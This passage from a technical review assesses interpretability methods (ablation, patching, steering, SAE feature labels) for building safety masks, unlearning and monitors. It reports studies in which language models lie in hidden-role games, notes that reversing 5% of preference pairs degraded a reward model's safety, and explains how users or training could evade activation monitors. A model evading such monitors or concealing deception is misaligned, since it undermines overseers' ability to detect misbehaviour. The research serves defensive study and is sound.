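For example, three attention heads in GPT-2 are largely responsible for writing "Mary" in sentences like the one above. The model normally favours the right name by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

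Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model writes "Mary" if either part A or part B supplies the name. Removing A alone or B alone changes nothing, and neither does removing part C, which has nothing to do with names. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one part at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup like B from an irrelevant part like C. More exact measurements of the same kind would not help.

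Their solution is to remove the known parts first and then measure how much more each remaining part matters than it did before. On GPT-2, this distinguished the eight documented backups from the other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation. It takes about twice as many runs as testing each part once, so it is practical wherever single tests are.

The ROC-AUC overstates the shortlist's purity, because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups. The ranking's average precision, which works like the purity score described earlier, was 0.56. The engineer also has to know which main parts to remove. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Without knowing where to start, an engineer would have to search for combinations, and 16,384 features make about 134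 million pairs to test on every prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on when something fails. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of removing these neurons' signal all at once, they reduced it in steps and measured what other parts of the model contributed at each step. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

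contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for removed and −1 for reversed. Own is what the other part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The part normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +1. Someone who compared only these two points would think a backup had switched on, although the part followed the same rule throughout.

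Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted each part's contribution at two others to within about 9% of that part's range. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

If this is common, engineers could find some backups before removing anything, by looking for parts that work against the behaviour they want to control. An engineer who kept only the parts with helpful effects would discard these backups. But the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task and from parts chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Other behaviours may have backups that are dormant.

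### Patching and ablation can disagree

Two exact tests of the same part can also give different results. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs a case in which every patch changes the model's answer but no single ablation does. Suppose a model answers yes when the sum of two parts is positive and no when it is negative.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum | Answer |
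|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Prompt B, part 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Prompt B, part 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The patch moves the sum by 1.5, the difference between part 1's values on the two prompts. The ablation moves it by only 0.5, the size of part 1's value on prompt B. Both tests are correct, and no part of this model compensates for another. An engineer would think part 1 was decisive after running only the patch, but dispensable after running only the ablation.

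The better test is the one that most resembles the planned control. If an engineer plans to switch a feature off, ablation imitates that change. A large patching effect shows that the feature can change the answer when it takes a value from another prompt, but not that switching it off would change the answer.

A part of a model can also matter on one prompt without carrying anything that works on another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads whose removal hurts the model's performance on one kind of prompt more than on others. Restoring a head's original activations can repair the damage, but this doesn't show that the same activations would make the model perform the same task on a different prompt.

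### The reference value matters

Removing a part of a model means giving it some other value, and that value can itself do damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this happens. Deletion takes away information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

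To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the part. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from a different constant must come from spoofing. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the least damaging constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median part, so nearly nine-tenths of the typical effect of zero-ablation came from the choice of zero. It did 33.0% as much damage as the part's average, so mean ablation was better but still mostly measured spoofing.

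The choice of replacement value also changes which parts seem important. Li and Janson compared each option with patching from a matched prompt that has different names, which keeps most other information intact. The rank correlation with patching was 0.91 for the least damaging constant, 0.83 for the average and 0.59 for zero.

These results are for attention heads and whole layers, where there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, because the feature is zero on most tokens. But it could still be unnatural in context. If a text is plainly about explosives and the explosives feature is set to zero while all the related features are active, the model may be in a state it never reaches by itself.

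Ahmad and colleagues show how much the strength of zero-ablation can vary from one prompt to the next. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that the neutral value is 2, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to zero takes it past neutral and past its value for "false", to a signal strength of −2 on a scale where −1 is a full reversal. If the two values were 3 and 2.8, the same ablation would give −29. An average over many prompts therefore mixes tests of very different strengths, none of which the engineer chose.

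### The prompts matter too

An effect measured on one set of prompts may not hold on another, even when a person would say the task is the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) had Gemma-2-2B add two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the connections between the model's parts by how much they mattered.

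The rankings fell into about five groups: problems where both numbers had the same number of digits, where the lengths differed by one, where the first number was longer, where the second was longer, and where the second had only one digit. The rankings still had some similarity, since a looser standard put all 64 in one group. But a person adding 12,345 and 67 uses the same method in either order, and the model apparently does not. For some pairs of lengths, changing the order also changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

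For a safety control, the equivalent mistake would be to test a feature only on direct questions about explosives and then rely on the result for questions framed as stories. Running 16,000 direct questions instead of 1,600 would make the result more precise for direct questions but wouldn't show whether it holds for stories. The engineer has to choose prompts that vary in the same ways as real use, including the ways someone might try to get around the control.

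### Does steering reveal what ablation misses?

Steering can avoid the problem of backups because it adds a signal instead of removing one. If three features each carry part of a concept, ablating one leaves the other two, but strengthening any one of them may be enough to make the concept appear in the model's output.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents its usual assistant character and the roles it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest that this is because concepts are split among features and because the model can recover information removed at one token by using another. They therefore steered each feature in both directions and had a language model describe any consistent change in the text.

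The researchers used twice each feature's peak activation so that the changes would be easy to see. A push that strong makes a missed effect less likely, but it can also take the model well outside its normal range, where almost any direction might have some visible effect.

They checked for this by steering with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths similar to those of real features. To pass the test, a direction had to produce the same effect in at least 10 of the 12 texts in a group, for at least two of the six groups. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed, so passing is very weak evidence that a feature has a particular function in the model.

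The directions' effects were more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Some real features made a character in a role-play admit to being an AI or start behaving like an assistant, but none of the 150 random directions did either. A steering test is much stronger when the engineer predicts a specific effect in advance and checks how often random directions produce it.

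## Can labels choose what to switch off or edit?

To build a mask, an engineer chooses which parts to change, how strongly to change them, and when to apply the mask. A typical mask might set 20 of 16,000 features to zero or to a large negative value. It might apply to every text, only to suspicious texts, or only during training. Labels mainly help the engineer choose the parts.

Choosing the wrong parts to switch off or edit can leave the harmful behaviour in place, because other parts also produce it, and can damage useful abilities that depend on the chosen parts.

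*From Correlation to Cause* gives an example of a harmless behavior surviving ablation. Ablating one name feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer, and had little effect on other prompts. But the average preference was 3.71 to begin with, and after the researchers ablated fifteen such features together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Ablating these features would have failed to stop the model from naming people, even though the features did what their labels suggest.

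### SAFER: ratings that feed a decision

*SAFER* is a rare published case in which a language model's reading of features decides what happens next. The method starts from about 102,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected answer to the same prompt. For each of 16,384 features in the reward model, it adds up the activations on preferred answers (h⁺) and on rejected answers (h⁻) and calculates

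s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 10, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 20/50 = 0.40, but one with totals of 0.3 and 0.1 scores only 0.02.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rate each of the highest-ranking features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts that activate the feature. They kept the 32 features rated 5.

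The researchers used these 32 features to find the training pairs that teach safety most strongly, reversed the preference in those pairs, and trained a new reward model. Reversing 5% of the pairs this way cut the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3. Reversing a random 5% left safety at 92.8. When the researchers chose pairs by the reward model's own scores instead, safety fell to 77.7, but chat also fell, to 57.5. Choosing pairs by the features therefore targeted safety quite specifically.

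Using the features to improve the model had a smaller effect. Removing the worst-scoring pairs raised the safety score to 94.2 at best. Removing random pairs gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so the gain is only slightly larger than the noise.

None of this tests the rating step. The researchers varied the layer, the SAE's size and sparsity, the number of features and the constant C, but every version that used features also used GPT-4o's ratings. The activation ranking alone might have done about as well, because most of the 100 top-ranked features already had ratings near 5. In another comparison, GPT-4o mini scored the pairs without any features and did poorly, which suggests that the features add something to a language model's judgement of the texts but doesn't show that the ratings improve on the ranking.

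The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 500 random features, and the two matched more than 80% of the time. But GPT-4o and the human raters read the same activating texts, so their agreement supports only claims about which inputs activate a feature.

GPT-4o described feature 11702 as being about avoiding harmful content, and the human description was similar. An engineer who had only those descriptions would wrongly count the feature as a sign of safe behaviour. *SAFER* uses activation data to decide this, and it counts the feature as a sign of unsafe behaviour because the feature was more active on rejected answers.

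In one small causal test, the researchers multiplied a refusal feature by five, and the scores of preferred answers rose by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs but only 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. Multiplying a feature that is already near zero changes almost nothing, so the chat result shows only that the feature is inactive on chat, not what it would do there if it were active.

### A repeatable choice can still be wrong

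In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven "selectors", or methods for choosing parts of a model, by switching off the parts each one chose. The parts were rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. One selector chose rows at random. Three others ranked rows by the size of their weights, their average activation, or a combination of the two called Wanda. The last three were integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a combination of both. These are attribution methods, which trace the model's output back to the rows that contributed to it.

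None of the seven uses labels. The activation-based selectors are the most similar to labels, since a label also comes from a record of when a part is active.

On five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the researchers zeroed the rows that each selector ranked least important. A good selector should leave the model nearly intact. They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts text about as well as if it were guessing among 10 equally likely tokens. They also checked how repeatable each ranking was, by comparing a ranking made from 8 text samples with one made from 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed:

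| Selector | Repeatability (rank correlation) | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most repeatable selectors did by far the most damage. Weights are fixed and average activations stabilize after a few texts, so a ranking built on them will be repeatable whether or not it is related to effects. The result may be a little unfair to Wanda, since its designers meant it for single weights and the researchers adapted it to whole rows. But on Qwen3-8B, too, repeatability did not imply validity.

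So even if a label passes the repeated scoring that van der Ben and colleagues recommend, the feature it describes may be the wrong one to switch off.

Eswar and colleagues then tried the harder task of making a model refuse harmful requests by zeroing rows. For 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they estimated how much each row pushed the model towards openings such as "Sure" and away from openings such as "I must decline". They zeroed the rows that pushed the model towards compliance on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, and tried to spare rows that matter for language in general.

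As a control, they zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, with the control averaged over three random masks.

| Subject of the request | LRP mask | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
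| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

Finding the right layers is therefore not enough. The comparison somewhat favors the LRP masks, because the researchers tuned the settings for those masks and then used the same settings for the controls, but tuning is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for crime and medical requests. The unedited model already refused 49% of the hate requests, so the real gain there is about 32 points, not 54.

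A bad mask can also be worse than none. Choosing rows by average activation lowered refusal of hate requests from 49% to 12%.

Even the good masks damaged useful abilities. Those for hate and crime lowered the model's score on school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. They also made it refuse 57% to 88% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 30%. The medical and legal masks zeroed up to 10% of all rows and reduced the maths score to about zero, so their refusal rates in the table come from a barely usable model.

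The masks from LRP and from integrated gradients shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows, yet both produced refusals. Many different masks can therefore work, which makes it easier for an engineer to find one using a rough guide such as a label. The small overlap also means that a mask can work without containing every part that matters.

### Unlearning with masks chosen from data

Unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model, and several recent methods use activation data to choose what to mask. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails. For each feature, it averages the squared activation on texts about the unwanted subject and divides this by the same average on ordinary texts. In the biosecurity experiment, the researchers shortlisted the 5% of features with the highest ratios, then selected the 20 of these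 that were most active on the unwanted subject.

The researchers justify this with a simple model of a feature's effect:

effect of ablation = k × average squared activation

where k is how sensitive the output is to that feature. The ratio is a sound guide under this model, because k is the same on both sets of texts and cancels out. The final ranking is less sound. Suppose feature A has an average squared activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, while feature B has 1 and 10. A ranks higher, but ablating B has 2.5 times the effect.

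The mask applies only to suspicious texts. The method measures the share of tokens on which at least one of the 20 features is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, it sets all 20 features to −500 on every token.

The researchers tested this on 522 biosecurity questions that Gemma-2-2B had always answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best competing method, which edits the model's weights, reduced it to 50%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed above 99%.

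Muhamed and colleagues also chose features by their labels alone, searching Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking the top 20 results for each. Masks built from these features also beat the rival methods. This is the best evidence so far that labels can be used to choose a mask.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The label masks used a different SAE from the data masks, and the researchers tried nine thresholds for deciding which texts were suspicious and highlighted the best, so the two kinds of mask can't be compared fairly. The test of useful abilities was also too easy. For the biology mask, the general-knowledge questions covered history, computer science, geography and human aging. A mask built from labels such as "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" might remove the model's knowledge of school biology, and those questions would hardly reveal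 the loss.

The most serious problem is that the labels may have worked only as detectors. Detecting biology text requires input accuracy, which is the strength of ordinary labels. Once the method has flagged a text, pushing any 20 features to −500 might disrupt the model so badly that it answers at random. Keeping the same detector but pushing 20 random features to −500 would test this, but Muhamed and colleagues do not report that control.

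Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, did compare their mask with a random one. They rank neurons in the last four blocks of a model by how much their average activation varies across unwanted texts, and typically keep the top 5%. Small trained networks then multiply each chosen neuron's activation at every token by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 on unwanted texts and close to 1 on others. When the researchers instead used the same number of random neurons from the same layers, the models answered almost as if no unlearning had happened.

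The choice of neurons clearly mattered, but perhaps not because they were specific to the unwanted subject. When the researchers repeated the selection on texts that the model was supposed to remember, it picked 27% of the same neurons in Llama and 59% in Qwen. Yet Qwen forgot far more thoroughly, scoring 0.98 compared with Llama's 0.67 on a scale where 1 means that nothing in the answer matches the original wording. The selection may mostly find neurons that matter for any text, while the small networks make the forgetting specific. A tougher control would use neurons that vary strongly on ordinary texts.

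Choosing fewer neurons didn't make the edit less damaging either. In Phi, another small model, selecting the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 5% cut the score for general usefulness from 0.38 to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues think that the networks compensated by suppressing the selected neurons more strongly. For the same reason, an engineer who keeps only the few features with the most convincing labels could end up with a smaller mask that is no safer.

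### When the choice of mask makes no difference

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found no benefit from carefully choosing which weights to edit. They tested SalUn, a popular method that retrains an image classifier to give wrong answers for one class, such as cats. SalUn lets only the weights with the largest gradients on pictures of cats change. The researchers compared this selection with a random one of the same size and with letting all the weights change, and kept everything else the same.

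In all three cases, the classifier completely stopped recognising the class, but its internal activations still held information about it. The researchers averaged the activations for five pictures of the forgotten class, then checked how often other pictures of that class came closest to this average. They did so 93.2% of the time with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% after retraining from scratch without the class. A statistical test confirmed that the three methods were within five points of each other. On a second image set with 100 classes, this measure was too noisy to show whether the methods were equivalent, but a probe again found no meaningful difference.

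The reason seems to be that about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers before masking, so every mask changed the same region. SalUn's masks weren't specific to a class either. Masks for two different classes overlapped about as much (0.397) as a class's mask and one made from the pictures to keep (0.395). The overlap expected by chance is 0.333.

A likely reason random masks worked here but failed for Eswar and for Prenkaj is that the edits leave different amounts of freedom. SalUn trains the classifier on its answers, so the training can use whatever weights are available. Eswar and colleagues zero their rows once and do no training. Prenkaj and colleagues train only on the numbers that multiply the neurons, never on the model's answers, so training can't make up for a poor choice of neurons. If this is right, the choice of parts matters most when a mask simply switches them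 off, as an engineer working from labels would probably do.

Some research on language models suggests that an engineer could know exactly where a model stores something and still have to test where to edit it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which editing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge as well as editing targeted regions did. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers could accurately identify where they had inserted knowledge, but the location did not predict the better place to intervene.

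### Ablation during use and during training

Masking the same features at different times can also give opposite results. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a small model on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The warnings hardly helped, as the model wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after training on insecure code without warnings and 16.7% before any of this training.

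Enkhbayar then identified four SAE features that were unusually active when a model wrote insecure code. Setting all four to zero during use left the rate at 88%. Setting them to zero during further training cut it to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

Enkhbayar argues that other features and pathways carry the behaviour when these four are off. Training with the four features off changes the weights, so it can alter those other pathways too. This explanation fits the earlier discussion of backups, but the experiment doesn't show that these were the right four features, because further training can change a model's behaviour by itself. To separate the effect of further training from the effect of switching off these four features, one would need to repeat the training with nothing switched off, and again with four random features switched off. The models were also small, with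 at most three billion parameters.

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether a mask works better during use or during training when an attacker tries to restore the lost knowledge. They trained the model on the biosecurity questions themselves for ten passes. When the mask was on only during use, accuracy gradually recovered. When it was on only during the attacker's training, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes and then began to recover. Masking during training requires the developer to control that training, as when customers fine-tune a model through a company's service. It also only delayed the recovery, much as *BLOCK-EM* found that misalignment came back with prolonged training.

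The effect of masking features during training therefore depends on what the rest of the model can learn to do without them, and an engineer could not determine that from any label for those features.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a mask chosen from labels with one of the same size chosen by causal tests. Muhamed and colleagues came closest, but they tried one kind of mask chosen from labels and another chosen from activations.

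The experiment would be fairly simple. Using one model, one SAE and one layer, researchers could choose 20 features in each of four ways:

- by ordinary labels, with a language model picking the features most relevant to the dangerous subject
- by the same labels, after discarding features with low output scores
- by activation data, as Dynamic SAE Guardrails does
- by causal tests, using attribution patching to find 200 candidates and exact ablation to choose among them

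They would also need random masks of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sensibly averages over ten random sets for each mask it tests. But with SAE features, random sets are too weak a comparison. In the SAE that Muhamed and colleagues used for their main results, about 142 of the 16,000 features are active on a typical token. A random set of 20 would contain an active feature on only about one token in six, so ablating it would usually do nothing. The random features should therefore match the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they activate on the dangerous subject.

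The researchers should test all the masks with the same detector for suspicious texts, and again with no detector. Otherwise the label mask could outperform the others just by recognising the subject. To make the comparison fair, they could increase the strength of each mask until it lowers accuracy by one point on harmless questions, including closely related ones such as school biology. They could then measure how much dangerous knowledge remains, immediately and after brief retraining.

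The label mask has to be judged by its effect on the model's behaviour. *LACUNA* (2026), which provides a test model with knowledge in known locations, points out that judging one method of locating knowledge by its agreement with another is circular. Grading the label mask by how many features it shares with the causal mask would be circular in the same way.

With 522 questions and accuracy around 40%, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between two masks. Testing 200 candidates on every question would take 104,400 runs, or 7 to 12 minutes at the speeds Zhang and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-9B, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

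On present evidence, the label mask would probably work well with a good detector, because the detector can compensate for features whose effects are unrelated to their labels. Without a good detector, it would probably do worse than the causal mask, though nobody knows by how much.

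## Can labels choose what a monitor watches?

A monitor can watch features that don't cause the behaviour, as long as they are active when it occurs and inactive when it doesn't. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a game that rewards deception, and found two SAE features that detected the deception well. Steering with those features did not make the model lie less, so they would be no use in a mask, but they could still work in a monitor.

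Ordinary labels, which describe when a feature is active, should therefore suit monitors better than masks.

### When a signal without a causal role fails

A feature that doesn't cause a behaviour can track it only while the two occur together. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building a monitor for harmful requests. One of the SAE features that best separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. In that early version of the data, the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A monitor built on this feature would have scored well on similar data but missed harmful requests phrased as questions.

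Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). A feature that activates mainly on punctuation separated the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

Deliberate pressure is a bigger threat than careless data. A user who learns what sets off the monitor can rephrase a request to avoid it. A developer who trains a model to avoid alerts may teach it to stop producing the signal while continuing the behaviour. A signal that the behaviour depends on offers some protection, because suppressing it should also weaken the behaviour, unless backup parts of the model take over. So a signal with no causal role is reasonable to monitor in ordinary traffic, but much riskier when a person has a reason to separate it from the behaviour or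 training rewards doing so.

### Choosing a feature by its label or on examples

The simplest way to use labels in a monitor is to search for one that names the concept and watch the feature it describes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. It used 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four SAEs, covering two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, and treated each label as a concept to detect. Every concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it, and about 72 test texts. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a label about river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

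The researchers compared two ways of choosing a single SAE feature. One takes the feature that has the label. The other ignores labels and takes whichever feature in the dictionary best separates the training texts. They also tested methods that don't use an SAE. One of the simplest, difference in means, finds a direction w:

w = average activations on texts with the concept − average activations on texts without it

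A token's score is h · w, where h is the token's activations. In a layer with two neurons, if the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), then w is their difference, (2, 1). A token with activations (2, 3) then scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

The table gives the average ROC-AUC for all twelve methods.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
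| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| **SAE feature chosen on examples** | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | **0.917** |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
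| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| **SAE feature chosen by its label** | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | **0.695** |
| Main direction of variation in positive texts | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 |

Choosing the feature using examples instead of its label raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917. Both methods use one feature from the same SAE, so the gap of 0.22 is roughly the performance lost by trusting a label. If every label were either as good as a choice made using examples or no better than chance, an average of 0.695 would mean that about 47% of the labels work.

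The gap was 0.17 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.27 for Gemma-2-9B, whose SAEs had larger dictionaries. This fits Puri and colleagues' finding that labels get worse as dictionaries grow, although the models differ in other ways too.

The gap probably overstates how much performance is lost by trusting a label, because a method that learns from the examples could partly learn to tell two models' writing apart. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that express each concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary texts that don't. Even without access to the model's activations, the classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the SAE feature chosen on examples. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits the problem, but only the test set contained them.

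The labels were also fairly weak. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the feature may have poor sensitivity.

Harmful behaviour appears in far fewer than half of texts, so the researchers also added 3,600 texts without the concept, which reduced the share expressing it to about 1%. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and features chosen by label still did poorly.

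Price is not a good reason to rely on labels here. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 cost under a cent, not much more than writing and testing one label with EleutherAI's pipeline. The advantage of labels is that an engineer can browse them before deciding what to look for, while using examples requires choosing a concept first.

The best detectors were often poor at steering. On *AxBench*'s steering test, SAE features chosen using examples scored 0.157 out of 2, slightly below the 0.165 for features chosen by label. The linear probe, which was nearly the best detector, scored 0.098. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, but that wouldn't change the detection scores.

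### Features labelled "deception"

A language model can easily write texts about bridges or tourism. Monitoring for deception is harder, because the monitor has to detect a model that is lying rather than a text about lies.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden leader wins by concealing their team. Each model read an invented transcript of the game up to the sixth round, learned that it was the hidden leader, and had to respond when the other players demanded to know its team. All 38 models lied at least once.

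The researchers then examined labelled SAE features in a Gemma 2 model. Only one of the features they expected to respond, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples.

These labels may accurately describe the text that activates the features. But the lie can be a plain sentence such as "I am a Snail", from a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. A feature that activates on stories of betrayal has no obvious reason to activate on that sentence. If the labels are accurate, the mistake is to assume that a feature that responds to text about deception also responds to the act of deceiving, and describing the activating text more accurately would not prevent that mistake.

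Steering also failed. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched Llama 3.3 70B for features with labels related to deception and turned them down or up as far as the software allowed. They tried more than 100 features across their experiments, and none stopped the model from lying about its team. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the software worked for at least some simple subjects.

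In a second task, activations looked more useful without labels. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses into trades, refusals and an intermediate group. Average SAE activations differed between trades and refusals. The two groups also formed separate clusters in t-SNE plots, which place similar items close together.

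DeLeeuw and colleagues take the contrast as evidence against relying on labels, but the two tests also used different tasks and models. The labelled features were tested on detecting lies in a game, on Gemma, while the unlabelled activations were tested on separating trading from refusing, on Llama. A model that makes a trade also writes about different things from one that refuses, so the clusters may reflect the subject of the text. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which fit that explanation.

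The evidence is also thin. The game had between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the researchers judged the separation in the trading task from plots and heatmaps, without measuring how many new responses it would classify correctly. They describe the findings as preliminary. A controlled test would choose one set of features using their labels and another using examples of lies, then compare the two sets on new games with the same model.

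Examples of deception can be quite artificial and still useful. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on text in which they told a model to pretend to be dishonest. These probes consistently detected deception in their game with a ROC-AUC above 0.95.

### Do probes read what the model uses?

A probe avoids the errors in labels, but it may still rely on features that play no part in the behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) tested this with a probe that classifies factual statements as true or false. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly, gave it 1,600 statements and recorded whether it favoured "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

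The researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's, and again by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give less than one.

They then ablated features near the top of both rankings (shared features) and, for comparison, equal numbers of random features and of features near the top of the probe's ranking only (probe-only features). Ablating shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Reaching 27% required ablating 54 shared features, and ablating 16 of them changed only 13%.

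The gap narrowed further when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers (about 98 of 800), and probe-only features changed 8.5% (68 of 800). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

Ranking features by direction also ignores how active they are. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is

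contribution = activation × (feature's direction · probe's direction)

Suppose feature A has a match of 0.5 with the probe and an activation of 0.2, while feature B has a match of 0.2 and an activation of 5. Match times activation gives a contribution of 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B, but ranking by direction alone puts A first. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, they found features that changed nearly three times as many answers.

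| What the researchers ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 features chosen by direction and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features chosen by direction only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features chosen by gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

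So this probe did track something the model uses, which the researchers acknowledge despite the paper's title. But ablation did not make the model honest. In one test with the shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

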